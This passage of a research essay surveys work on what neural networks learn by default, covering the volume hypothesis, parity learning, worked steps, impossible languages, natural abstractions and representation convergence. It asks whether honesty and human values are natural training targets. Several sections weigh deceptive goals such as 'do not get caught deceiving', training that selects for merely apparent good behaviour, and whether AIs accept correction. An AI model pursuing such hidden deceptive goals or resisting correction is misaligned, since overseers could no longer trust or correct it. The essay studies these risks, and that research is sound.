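According to the volume hypothesis, the weight settings that generalise well fill most of the space of settings that fit the training data, so almost any method of finding a fit will probably find one that generalises well. If that is right, researchers could estimate how natural a target is by drawing random weights. If gradient descent instead finds settings that generalise well but are rare, then what a network learns depends heavily on the path that training takes. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training finds whichever mechanism most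 easily improves behaviour is about that path.

Early evidence favoured the volume hypothesis. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* compared 11 training methods that use gradients and two that don't. They differed somewhat in accuracy, but all of them generalised far better than a linear model. For *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard and others trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts and counted how often each function appeared. To a first approximation, the frequencies matched those from random weights that happened to fit the same data. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each step from a small random batch of examples.)

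Chiang, Ni and colleagues stated the hypothesis most directly in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023). They confirmed that bad solutions exist and that ordinary training doesn't find them, then trained networks without gradients, in some cases by guess-and-check. With small training sets, these networks were about as accurate as those trained with SGD.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced much of that agreement to the starting weights. They repeated the comparison with 16 images of handwritten 0s and 7s, producing 2,000 networks by each method. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess-and-check 82.8%. But those weights were large, so the loss was close to zero as soon as a network classified the 16 images correctly. The gradients then became tiny, and SGD practically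 stopped improving the network. With standard starting weights, SGD averaged 96.3%, while the average for guess-and-check did not change.

Peleg and Hein used SGD to continue training networks that guess-and-check had found, and nearly all of them improved. They conclude that the best solutions fill only a small part of the space of solutions that fit the training data. The architecture still accounts for much of the accuracy in this experiment. A learner with no bias would get half of the new images wrong, while random networks that fit the 16 examples got about 17% wrong. Gradient descent reduced this to about 4%.

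Wider networks did better when SGD trained them, but random networks that fit the data did about equally well at every width. Extra layers hurt random networks and either hurt trained ones or made no difference, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. However, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that guess-and-check gets worse with width and better with depth in matrix factorisation, a simplified setting that theorists often use in place of full networks.

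With 32 training examples, the most that Peleg and Hein used, a random yes-or-no function fits the labels only about once in 4 billion tries. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used methods from molecular simulation, instead of guessing, to estimate the volume of weight settings for each combination of training loss and test performance. They did this for four tasks with between 40 and 2,500 training examples. At low training loss, the typical setting generally did better on new data than the networks that standard training found. The published version (2026) adds that this advantage is larger in narrow networks, and in one task it had faded by a width of 1,000.

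### From 30 examples to 600

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the results conflicted because the studies used different amounts of data, so they tested amounts in between. Each weight in their networks is either +1 or −1, which makes counting easier, but even the smallest network has 75,958 weights and 2^75,958 possible settings. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics to estimate how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy.

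The algorithm starts with one network and repeatedly proposes flipping a few of its weights, usually three to nine. At every step, it raises its estimate of how common the current network's combination of accuracies is. It always accepts a move to a combination with a lower estimate, but only sometimes accepts a move to one with a higher estimate. This steers it away from common combinations and towards rare ones. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are correct up to a constant factor. The longest run took 645 hours.

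The team used three networks and two sets of images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), each with ten categories. The table shows the results for the basic network. The "Random" column gives the most common test accuracy among settings that classify every training image correctly. The other columns give the average accuracy after training with full gradient descent, which uses all the examples at each step, and with SGD.

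| Images | Training examples | Random | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Across all three networks and both sets of images, full gradient descent outperformed random sampling by 21 to 30 percentage points with 30 examples, 8 to 17 points with 300, and 5 to 14 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more with more data.

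Most of the narrowing happened between 30 and 300 examples. From 300 to 600, SGD's lead shrank in three of the six cases and grew slightly in the other three. The trend also depends on the measure, because a lead in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods approach a perfect score. With 30 examples of digits, the random version of the basic network made 1.7 times as many mistakes as the version from full gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The experiment is consistent with the gap eventually closing, but 600 examples are too few to establish that it does.

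Typical solutions and trained solutions can differ even when their test accuracy is equal. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that had learned modular arithmetic, which is addition that wraps around as on a clock face. After the networks had memorised some new, noisy data, those sampled from high-volume regions still got about 95% of the original task right, while those trained with a common variant of gradient descent dropped to about 75%.

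Pakman and colleagues also argue that the volume hypothesis follows from simplicity bias and isn't a separate explanation. Whether a network generalises well depends on the target as well as the network. If the true labels followed a complicated rule, the same high-volume settings would misclassify new images. So even if good image classifiers fill most of the available space, it doesn't follow that honest systems do too.

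*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, by Scherlis and Belrose (2025), studies individual networks. Belrose also co-wrote the parody about overfitting. Pakman and colleagues point out that this approach measures the volume of a region with low training error, not the share of such regions that generalise. The volume of a trained network's region converts directly into bits, but the function the network computes may take fewer bits, because distant weight settings can compute the same function and add to its probability. Such measurements could replace the invented lengths in calculations like Hubinger's, but someone would first need a network known to have the goal in question.

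### Large language models

The main result probably also holds for large language models. Many settings of their weights also produce the same function, and the argument that common functions must have short descriptions doesn't depend on the network's size. A count that treats all functions as equally likely should therefore be as poor a guide to large networks as to small ones.

The measurements themselves carry over less well. Apart from the random-label experiment, they come mainly from networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and from image classifiers trained on at most 10,000 examples. Yang and colleagues included a language model but adjusted only its final layer. Pakman and colleagues say they aimed to isolate basic geometric effects, not to model large-scale training. In a 2023 preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard and colleagues attributed much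 of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 to biases "well beyond just simplicity". The 2025 version suggests that these biases probably come from the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. If so, studying random weights would teach us less about a language model than about a small classifier.

Also, when developers train a language model to be honest, they start from a model that has already learned to predict text, not from random weights. The relevant prior is therefore the one over changes to that model. Random weights would almost never produce a system that writes English, let alone an honest or a deceptive one. To learn whether honesty or deception is more natural for an existing model, researchers would have to sample changes to it, and none of these experiments did so.

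"Simple" has a narrow meaning in this research. A Boolean network's function counts as simple if a compression algorithm can shorten its list of 128 outputs. For images, Mingard and colleagues estimated how densely the boundaries between categories are packed. Neither measure has much to do with how long a concept takes to define in English. Neither can rank "do not deceive" against "do not get caught deceiving", because each measure applies to a fixed list of inputs and outputs, and the two goals can produce identical outputs on any list where the reviewer catches every deception.

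## Simple targets that training fails to find

The Occam bound guarantees that a short function will generalise if it fits enough data, but training has to find that function first. Neural networks' preference for simple functions often helps with the search. The best-known case where it fails is parity. A parity rule outputs "odd" or "even" according to how many of a chosen set of input bits are on.

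Suppose the rule picks 50 of 100 bits. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose them, so specifying the choice takes about 97 bits, less than a third of the 312 bits in the earlier 20-token instruction. Any two of these rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Each random example therefore eliminates about half of the wrong candidates, and after 107 examples the chance that any wrong candidate survives is less than one in 1,000.

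A computer can also find the rule quickly, using linear algebra. It can combine two examples into a third, in which a bit is on if it was on in exactly one of them. The new example's label must be "odd" if exactly one of the two old labels was, and "even" otherwise. By combining examples this way, the computer can produce one in which only the first bit is on, whose label is "odd" only if the rule uses that bit. It then does the same for the other 99 bits. This method, Gaussian elimination, needs 100 independent examples and roughly a million steps. A random set of 110 examples contains 100 independent ones about 99.9% of the time.

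Ordinary gradient training does far worse. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks large enough to compute any parity of their inputs. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as the number of input bits grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing.

Training a larger model on more data did not solve the problem. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025), Singhal, Mishra and colleagues trained a language model with 75 million parameters on 100,000 examples of a rule that uses 10 bits out of 100. The model classified every training example correctly but only 50.7% of new ones. They calculated that a program that fitted the same examples and was as short as the true rule would be at least 99.5% accurate. The examples contained enough information to learn the rule, but gradient descent didn't find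 it.

### Why the gradient carries so little information

If we write each bit as −1 when it is on and +1 when it is off, a parity is the product of the chosen bits, which is −1 if an odd number of them are on and +1 if an even number are. When we multiply two different parities, the bits they share cancel out, leaving the parity of the bits that only one of them uses. Over random inputs, this product is +1 half of the time and −1 the other half, so the two parities are uncorrelated. A guess with 49 of the 50 bits right therefore agrees with the target on half of all inputs, the same as a guess with none right, so accuracy doesn't show whether a guess is close.

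Gradient descent depends on such hints. Let p(x) be the network's output, h(x) the target, and g(x) the rate at which the output changes when one particular weight increases. With a squared-error loss, the gradient for that weight is

average of p(x)g(x) − average of h(x)g(x).

The first average is the same for every target, so only the second contains information about which parity produced the labels. It measures how strongly g correlates with that parity. Since the N candidate parities are mutually uncorrelated, they behave like perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared correlations of g with all of them add up to at most the average of g². The squared correlation, averaged over the N parities, is therefore at most the average of g² divided by N.

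Adding this up over all the weights, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah obtain

variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/N,

where G² is an upper limit on the average squared size of the output's own gradient. Changing the target typically changes the gradient by no more than about G/√N.

| Rule | Candidates (N) | Bits to specify the choice | Largest typical signal, as a share of G |
|---|---|---|---|
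| 2 bits out of 100 | 4,950 | 13 | 1 in 70 |
| 4 bits out of 30 | 27,405 | 15 | 1 in 170 |
| 10 bits out of 100 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 44 | 1 in 4 million |
| 50 bits out of 100 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 97 | 1 in 320 trillion |

Training estimates the gradient from a batch of B examples, which leaves a random error of about G/√B. B has to be about as large as N for the signal to stand out from this error. So each extra bit of description roughly doubles the data this kind of training requires, whereas the Occam bound requires only 69 more examples when the permitted error is 1%. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) explains that if the signal is negligible, the outcome of training probably doesn't depend on the target.

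The bound holds for any network, so adding layers or units doesn't help. Training can also fail without getting stuck in a bad valley of the loss. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a class of models in which a path of falling loss leads out of a half-learned parity of n bits. But along any such path, the loss falls in proportion to the distance moved raised to a power of at least n/2. For 100 bits, that power is at least 50, so a small step hardly changes the loss at all.

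### Statistical queries and their exceptions

Theorists describe the same limitation more generally using statistical-query learners. Such a learner can query the average of any bounded quantity over the data but has no access to individual examples, and each answer may be wrong by up to some tolerance τ. Gradient descent with large batches and rounded numbers works much like this, since each gradient is a list of approximate averages.

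The Pythagorean argument implies that fewer than 1/τ² candidates can shift the true answer to a query by more than the tolerance τ. The learner may receive the same reply for all the others, so one query eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates. With 10²⁹ candidates and a tolerance of 0.001, the learner needs about 10²³ queries. For rules that use k bits out of n, where k is small and the tolerance is fixed, the number of queries grows as n^k, while the number of examples that would identify the rule grows only as k log n.

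This lower bound has important exceptions. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that gradient descent on one example at a time can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parity. They chose the network and its starting weights so that training imitates the other algorithm. A single example's gradient can reveal the example, and a suitably built network can store the examples and run something like Gaussian elimination on them.

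Batches can work too if the arithmetic is precise enough, according to *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021). If gradients are rounded to multiples of ρ, a purpose-built network can still imitate any such algorithm with batches smaller than 1/(8ρ). With ρ = 1/1,024, the limit is 127 examples. Once batches are much larger than log(n)/ρ², the method is no more powerful than statistical queries. The small-batch result also requires a designer to build the imitation into the network, whereas ordinary networks start from random weights.

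The lower bound also doesn't apply when there is only one candidate. The parity of all the input bits has a very short description, and a designer who knows that it is the target can build it in. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proves that an ordinary two-layer network learns the full parity in a reasonable number of steps if each starting weight is randomly +1 or −1, but that gradient descent with slightly noisy gradients does no better than chance if the starting weights are drawn from a bell curve. The target, architecture and data are the same in both cases, so description length can't explain the difference.

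Another way around the problem is to search for programs. Singhal and colleagues gave large language models 100 examples of the rule that uses 10 bits out of 100, asked for up to five candidate programs, and kept the one that did best on another 100 examples. GPT-5-Thinking found a program that was 100% accurate on new inputs when it could run code, but its programs did no better than chance when it could not. Gradient descent had also trained this model, on data that taught it to write and test programs. So a target that a network cannot learn from scratch can be easy for one that is already trained.

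Even this method failed on one target with a short program, the parity of a SHA-256 hash. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Every learner in the comparison stayed close to 50% accuracy. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner can learn every function that a computer can calculate quickly.

### Sparse parities

Ordinary training does find a parity that uses only a few bits. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested rules that use k = 2, 3 or 4 bits out of n = 10, 20 or 30, with 15 network configurations, several kinds of starting weights, and batches of between 1 and 1,024 examples. For every combination, there was at least one step size at which at least 5 of 25 attempts reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. On these small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with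 an exponent proportional to k, which is close to the statistical-query limit.

The error usually stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly. None of a million training runs succeeded almost at once, as some would have if the sudden drop came from networks searching at random until they got lucky.

The initial gradients explain how training finds the bits in the rule. One example is a neuron that responds when at least half of the bits are off. For a bit in the rule, the gradient on the neuron's weight reflects the neuron's correlation with the parity of the other k − 1 bits in the rule. For any other bit, it reflects the neuron's correlation with a parity of k + 1 bits. The neuron correlates slightly more with the smaller parity, so training moves the relevant weights a little faster, and they have moved further than the others long before the error falls.

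The difference between the two correlations is about n^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it takes roughly n^(k−1) examples. Ignoring constant factors, with n = 100 inputs, a rule with k = 3 bits needs 10,000 examples and a rule with k = 10 bits needs 10¹⁸. Gradient descent has a useful bias towards sparse parities, but the bias quickly stops helping as the number of bits grows.

### Staircases and leaps

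A target can involve many inputs and still be easy if training can learn it a piece at a time. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, identified a class of functions with this structure. Compare two functions of four unknown inputs among d, each input being +1 or −1:

- single product: z₁z₂z₃z₄
- staircase: z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄.

The single product is a parity, and training has to find all four inputs at once. In the staircase, z₁ correlates with the target by itself, so training finds it first. The term z₁z₂ then requires only one new input, as does each later term. The staircase takes longer to write down, but training learns it in about d steps, compared with about d³ for the single product. With 100 inputs, that is 100 steps rather than a million, again ignoring constants.

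To cover the cases in between, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define a function's leap. Arrange its terms in the order that keeps the additions as small as possible. The leap L is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds at once. The staircase has a leap of 1 and the single product a leap of 4. They conjecture that training takes about

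d^max(L − 1, 1)

steps for almost all functions that depend on a small, fixed number of inputs. They proved a version of this for a particular class of functions with bell-curve inputs, using two-layer networks and a modified training procedure.

In one experiment, a network with 100 inputs was trained to learn a sum of four products, which used the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 relevant inputs. The network learned the products in that order, with long plateaus in between. The last product took roughly d⁴ steps, where d is the number of inputs. On its own, a product of 14 inputs has a leap of 14, and the formula gives 100¹³ = 10²⁶ steps. The shorter products make the long one learnable, even though they make the target's description longer.

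A target can therefore be short to describe but hard to learn, or long to describe but easy to learn. In calculations like Hubinger's, which compare the bits needed for honest and deceptive objectives, the shorter objective is more probable. But a gradient learner may reach the longer one first if it can get there through intermediate steps that each reduce the loss.

### Learning from worked steps

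Developers can also include the intermediate steps in the training data. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, considered parities that use half of the input bits. For 64 bits out of 128, their method would label the parities of 32 pairs, then of 16 groups of four, and so on up to the final answer, for 63 labels in all. There are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to choose the 64 bits, but each of the first 32 labels depends on one of only 8,128 possible pairs, and each later label is the parity of two earlier ones.

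They proved that a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, can learn the task from such labels in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the input. The proof extends to any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, provided the data include enough of the intermediate results. They also cite an experiment in which intermediate calculations raised a language model's accuracy at adding eight-digit numbers from about 35% to over 99%.

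Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved a similar result for a simplified transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. Given correct intermediate steps, it can learn any such parity in a single gradient update. They then trained four versions on 100,000 examples with 64 input bits, 32 of which belonged to the rule:

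- The version that saw only final answers learned nothing.
- A version that trained on the steps, but had to build each one on its own earlier attempts, got many steps right and still never predicted the final answer better than chance, because its errors accumulated.
- A version that received the correct earlier steps during training solved the task.
- So did a version that ignored later steps until it had learned the earlier ones.

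The designers gave this transformer a component that turns the average of two bits into their parity, so it only had to learn which bits to combine. Whoever writes the intermediate labels also has to know the rule already, or at least be able to carry out the procedure.

Worked steps can help a model learn even when most training examples lack them. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues trained transformers to compute the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the examples listed the running parity after each bit, and the rest gave only the answer. When the model always output its most probable next token, its accuracy was still at chance after about 10 million examples.

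The model had nevertheless learned the procedure. About a quarter of its randomly sampled outputs contained the steps and a correct answer, and the others were guesses. The most probable output was still a guess because the list of steps begins with the first bit, and half of the guesses begin with the same token. After that token, continuing has a weight of 0.25 and stopping has a weight of 0.75/2 = 0.375, so stopping is more likely. Continuing becomes more likely only when more than a third of the examples include the steps, and the experiments found the same threshold.

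Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct final answers. Worked answers are nearly always right and guesses are right half the time, so keeping only correct outputs doubles the odds of a worked answer. One round raises the share of worked answers from 25% to 40%, which is already above the threshold. Accuracy rose to 100% after very little of this training.

Learning from reward still depends on what the training data contain. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studied a simplified transformer that had to follow a path through a network of points. Rewarding only the final answer led it to learn the step-by-step method, provided the training data contained enough easy cases with short paths. As the share of easy cases approached zero, learning became infeasible.

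A network may need worked steps only during training. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity from worked steps, then learn to give the answer immediately as training gradually removes them. In the experiments for *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), transformers trained only on final answers got 66% right with 8 bits and 50% with more. Models that also received targets for the running parities, but wrote out no steps, solved a parity task in 15 of 18 runs. The extra targets let training find an answer that the networks could already represent.

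### Impossible languages

Random parities are rare in ordinary data, and language is a more realistic test of unnatural rules. Linguists call a language impossible if its grammar breaks constraints that they believe all human languages obey. Noam Chomsky has argued that language models are poor theories of human language because they learn impossible languages easily.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered English in several ways, such as reordering the words of each sentence, and trained models on 100 million words of each version. They compared how well each model predicted new text in the version it was trained on. The models generally learned ordinary English best, though often by a small margin. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), a critical review, points out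 that the models learned several of the altered languages almost as easily, and that the hardest one consisted of randomly shuffled words.

Random shuffling is a poor test of naturalness because it makes text less predictable for any learner. A sentence of ten different words has 3.6 million possible orders, so shuffling can add up to 1.5 nats of uncertainty per word. Reversing every sentence adds none, since each reversed sentence has the same probability as the original. If a model does worse on reversed text, the cause is the model or its training.

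*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a small experiment that included such a comparison. The experiment trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, once on each language.

| Language | Final training loss | Equivalent number of equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.83 | 2.3 |
| English with negation that depends on parity | 1.63 | 5.1 |
| Reversed English | 1.81 | 6.1 |

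The reported gap for the parity rule, 0.80 nats per token, is suspiciously large. If the rule settles one yes-or-no question per sentence, a model that learned everything except the rule would lose at most 0.69 nats per sentence, or about 0.05 per token in a 15-token sentence. Something other than the difficulty of parity must account for most of the gap, but a single run isn't enough to identify it.

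*Anything Goes?* (2025) reproduced the 2024 difficulty ranking for shuffled versions of English with a tenth of the data. But *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) applied the method to other languages and found no stable boundary between possible and impossible ones. Models often learned the impossible version more easily than the real one. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls the ranking arbitrary, because nobody has quantified how far each altered language departs from a possible one.

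So far, the evidence suggests that language models learn some unnatural grammars more slowly or less well than real ones, and others about as easily. None of these studies found a barrier like the one for dense parities, where the learner makes no progress. However, they mostly measured how well models predict text on average, which could miss such a barrier. As the parity rule illustrates, a model could fail completely on a rule that affects one word per sentence, and its average loss would rise by only a few hundredths of a nat per token.

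## Are honesty and human values natural targets?

Ordinary training fails to learn dense parities, even though they are short to describe. Developers, however, want systems that tell the truth and care about people. If training can reach only natural targets, whether it can reach these goals depends on whether they are more like the concept "dog" or more like a parity over 50 arbitrarily chosen bits.

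Much of the optimism about this question comes from Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, that very different learners will converge on the same concepts.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the hypothesis a mathematical core. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

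- mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂;
- redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Temperature roughly meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Either chunk is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk provide no further information about the other.

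Suppose Bob's latent also accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can compute her latent from any such latent of Bob's exactly when hers is natural. If her latent is natural, X₁ and X₂ both contain it. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it determines hers. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, or X₂. If Alice can compute her latent whichever he chooses, she can compute it from each part alone.

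The theorem also holds approximately, which they illustrate with a coin. Carol's coin has an unknown chance of landing heads, and she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side wins each batch by coming up more often. Given the coin's bias, the flips are independent, so the bias mediates perfectly between the two batches. The winning side is almost redundant, because the second batch nearly always shows which side won the first. The first winner is in real doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 6%. After seeing the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first winner is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who describes the coin by its bias can recover Carol's result with at most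 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

Wentworth and Lorell don't apply their conditions to deception, but an example with invented numbers shows what the conditions would require. Let Λ be whether a sender intends to mislead, with even odds, and let X₁ and X₂ be two sets of the sender's messages. If each message independently lets a reader guess the intent correctly nine times in ten, one message leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty and fifteen leave less than 0.001. With fifteen messages in each set, intent is very nearly a natural latent. But a skilled liar writes messages that look honest, and if the messages contain no evidence of intent, a reader learns no more about it from fifteen than from one. Intent could still be natural over larger parts of the world, such as everything the sender knew beforehand and everything the sender did afterwards.

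### Objections to the hypothesis

Soares had similarly hoped that people and AIs would share many concepts, because "tree" and "window" might work like the average energy of a gas. Even a superintelligence has to use that average to predict one particle's velocity after a long time, just as people do, unless it can simulate every particle almost perfectly.

In a 2023 review, Soares nevertheless found the mathematics disappointing. Wentworth's main theorem at the time applied only to infinitely many variables and had no implications for the finite case. Another result assumed that a small summary of the data existed, when the hard part was to explain why such summaries exist so often. Wentworth called this "a great big gap" and admitted he had underestimated how hard the finite case would be. The 2025 theorem fixes the first problem, since it needs only two observables and accounts for errors.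 The second remains, because many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the two observables obey some fixed constraint and are otherwise independent.

Soares also expected that any definition loose enough to include windows would include a great many other abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and objectives would determine which ones it used. This is the counting argument applied to natural concepts. One commenter gave the example of a collection of dogs. Any subset may have something extra in common, such as grey fur and three legs, and 30 dogs have more than a billion subsets.

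Wentworth answers that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, with none arbitrarily close to another, so a few examples are enough to show which one somebody means. Children learn a new word from a handful of examples, and ten yes-or-no examples can separate at most 1,024 possible meanings. This is good evidence that people start with a short list of them. It is weaker evidence about AIs, because children share a brain design with the adults who teach them.

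Yudkowsky objected in 2024 that some concepts depend on how the thinker itself works, and he expects AIs and humans to have less overlap in these. He would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI, but "easy to understand" is a harder case, because an AI may have nothing that corresponds to human effort. He puts both human values and the acceptance of correction in this second category.

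Several people replied that an AI that predicts people has to model their inner workings, including what they value and what they find easy. Wentworth agreed that an AI might use such concepts only to predict humans, without applying them to itself or caring about them. The AI would then have the concepts, but it would remain an open question whether training can connect them to its goals.

### Do separately trained models converge?

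If the structure of the world makes some concepts natural to learn, models trained separately should learn similar ones. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that as models improve, their internal representations of the same inputs grow more alike, even across different architectures and kinds of data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" and extends the claim to the human brain, but notes that researchers disagree about what the representations are converging to.

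A representation is the list of numbers a network computes internally for an input. One way to compare two models is to check whether they place the same inputs close together, for instance whether a photograph's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also its nearest neighbours in the other. Another is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one model with those in the other and gives a score from 0 to 1.

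Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size inflates these similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keep the best match. Two models with 12 layers have 144 pairs, while two with 80 layers have 6,400, so larger models have more chances of a high score by luck. The team corrected for this by measuring how high the scores went after shuffling the inputs so that they no longer corresponded. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the rise in CKA with model size then largely disappeared, but the rise in neighbour overlap remained. Larger models agree more on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

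Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can make the CKA trend disappear when applied to the best match over many layers. They consider global convergence an open question.

Another challenge is that untrained networks can look more alike than trained ones. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average similarity score (CKA) of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. Shared architecture can evidently produce a high score without any shared knowledge. The trained models resembled each other most in how they processed their inputs and on problems where their reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical worry that some of the apparent agreement may be chance correlation rather than a shared picture of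 reality.

Neighbour overlap is probably the more relevant measure for learning a concept from few labels, because if two models place the same messages close together, the same few labels will pick out similar groups of messages in both. The evidence from neighbour overlap has also held up best. But these comparisons average over ordinary inputs, and none tests whether models agree on which half-truths are deceptive, let alone whether they agree with people.

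### Naming a concept the model already has

If a model already has a concept, a developer can select it instead of describing it. Suppose the model represents a million concepts. Selecting one takes log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits, however complicated the concept is. The Occam bound requires about 1,700 examples for an error of 1% and a 5% risk of a misleading sample.

If the model lacks the concept, training has to supply all of it. Carlsmith estimates an upper limit on the size of the concept "honesty". A model like GPT-4 has perhaps a trillion parameters. If at most 1% of them represent concepts of this kind, and the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts, then each takes up about a million parameters on average. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, that is 3.6 million bits, for which the bound requires about 250 million examples. Whether the model has the concept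 could therefore change the amount of data needed by a factor of about 150,000.

Wentworth made an early version of this argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A simulation of every molecule in a group of people contains their values but doesn't show where to find them, just as a molecular simulation of a forest doesn't show where to find the trees. Yet networks trained to predict images often represent "tree" with a single neuron or a simple combination of a few. Wentworth gave a 70% chance that training networks to predict would produce a similarly simple representation of human values.

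Developers would then train the system on data about what people want. Such data are always a proxy, because they record ratings or choices rather than the values themselves. Wentworth hoped that a system with a ready-made model of human values would use it to predict the data. This requires data that are good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal the details of how people produced the ratings or choices, and such data may not exist. He gave this step a 10–20% chance of success, and the whole path about a 10% chance in the short term. He most expected it to fail because developers would keep whichever systems looked well behaved, and so select for the appearance of good behavior.

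He later narrowed the claim. He gives at least an 85% chance that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions, but he is less certain that the concept of "human values" is itself one.

The 20-bit figure measures how much information it takes to name a concept, which is relevant only if training has some way to use the name. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's views, one commenter compared the problem to having an excellent phone line to someone who speaks another language, where more capacity doesn't help without a translation. Wentworth replied that bits which don't narrow the search towards human values aren't really information about human values. This is partly a dispute about words, but the commenter is right that in practice training needs a way to use the information. Training evidently has one for mathematics and programming, since the reinforcement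 learning experiments described earlier improved a model by changing very few numbers.

### If value is fragile

Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* argues that human value has several dimensions and that losing just one can make the future worthless. For example, a mind might want the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not care whether it had really done either. Another might make real discoveries with nobody there to experience them.

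This is a strong argument against writing values out by hand. If human values had 1,000 separate parts, and a programmer had a 99.9% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting them all right would be only 37%. The argument is weaker against pointing a system at a concept it has learned, because the concept already includes the parts. A system that adopts its whole model of what people value doesn't need a separate instruction to include novelty or friendship.

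Critics also doubt that the parts are as arbitrary as the essay suggests. One commenter argues that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to seek new information and keep its beliefs accurate, so something like curiosity should be common. The essay anticipates part of this reply, arguing that an efficient agent would explore only as much as its goal required and then repeat the best option indefinitely, whereas people want novelty for its own sake. The commenter accepts that an AI devoted to paperclips would still achieve far less of what humans value than one that shared human values.

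A pointer can also pick out the wrong concept. A model that predicts people well will distinguish what they value from what they say they value, what they choose in practice, and what they would approve of after seeing the results. Each of these concepts is useful for prediction, and each takes about 20 bits to name. They agree on most everyday examples but differ when a powerful system can shape what people say, choose and see. So the pointer argument replaces a thousand small chances of error with one large chance of picking the wrong concept, and the training data have to determine which concept is picked.

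### A model that reports what people would believe

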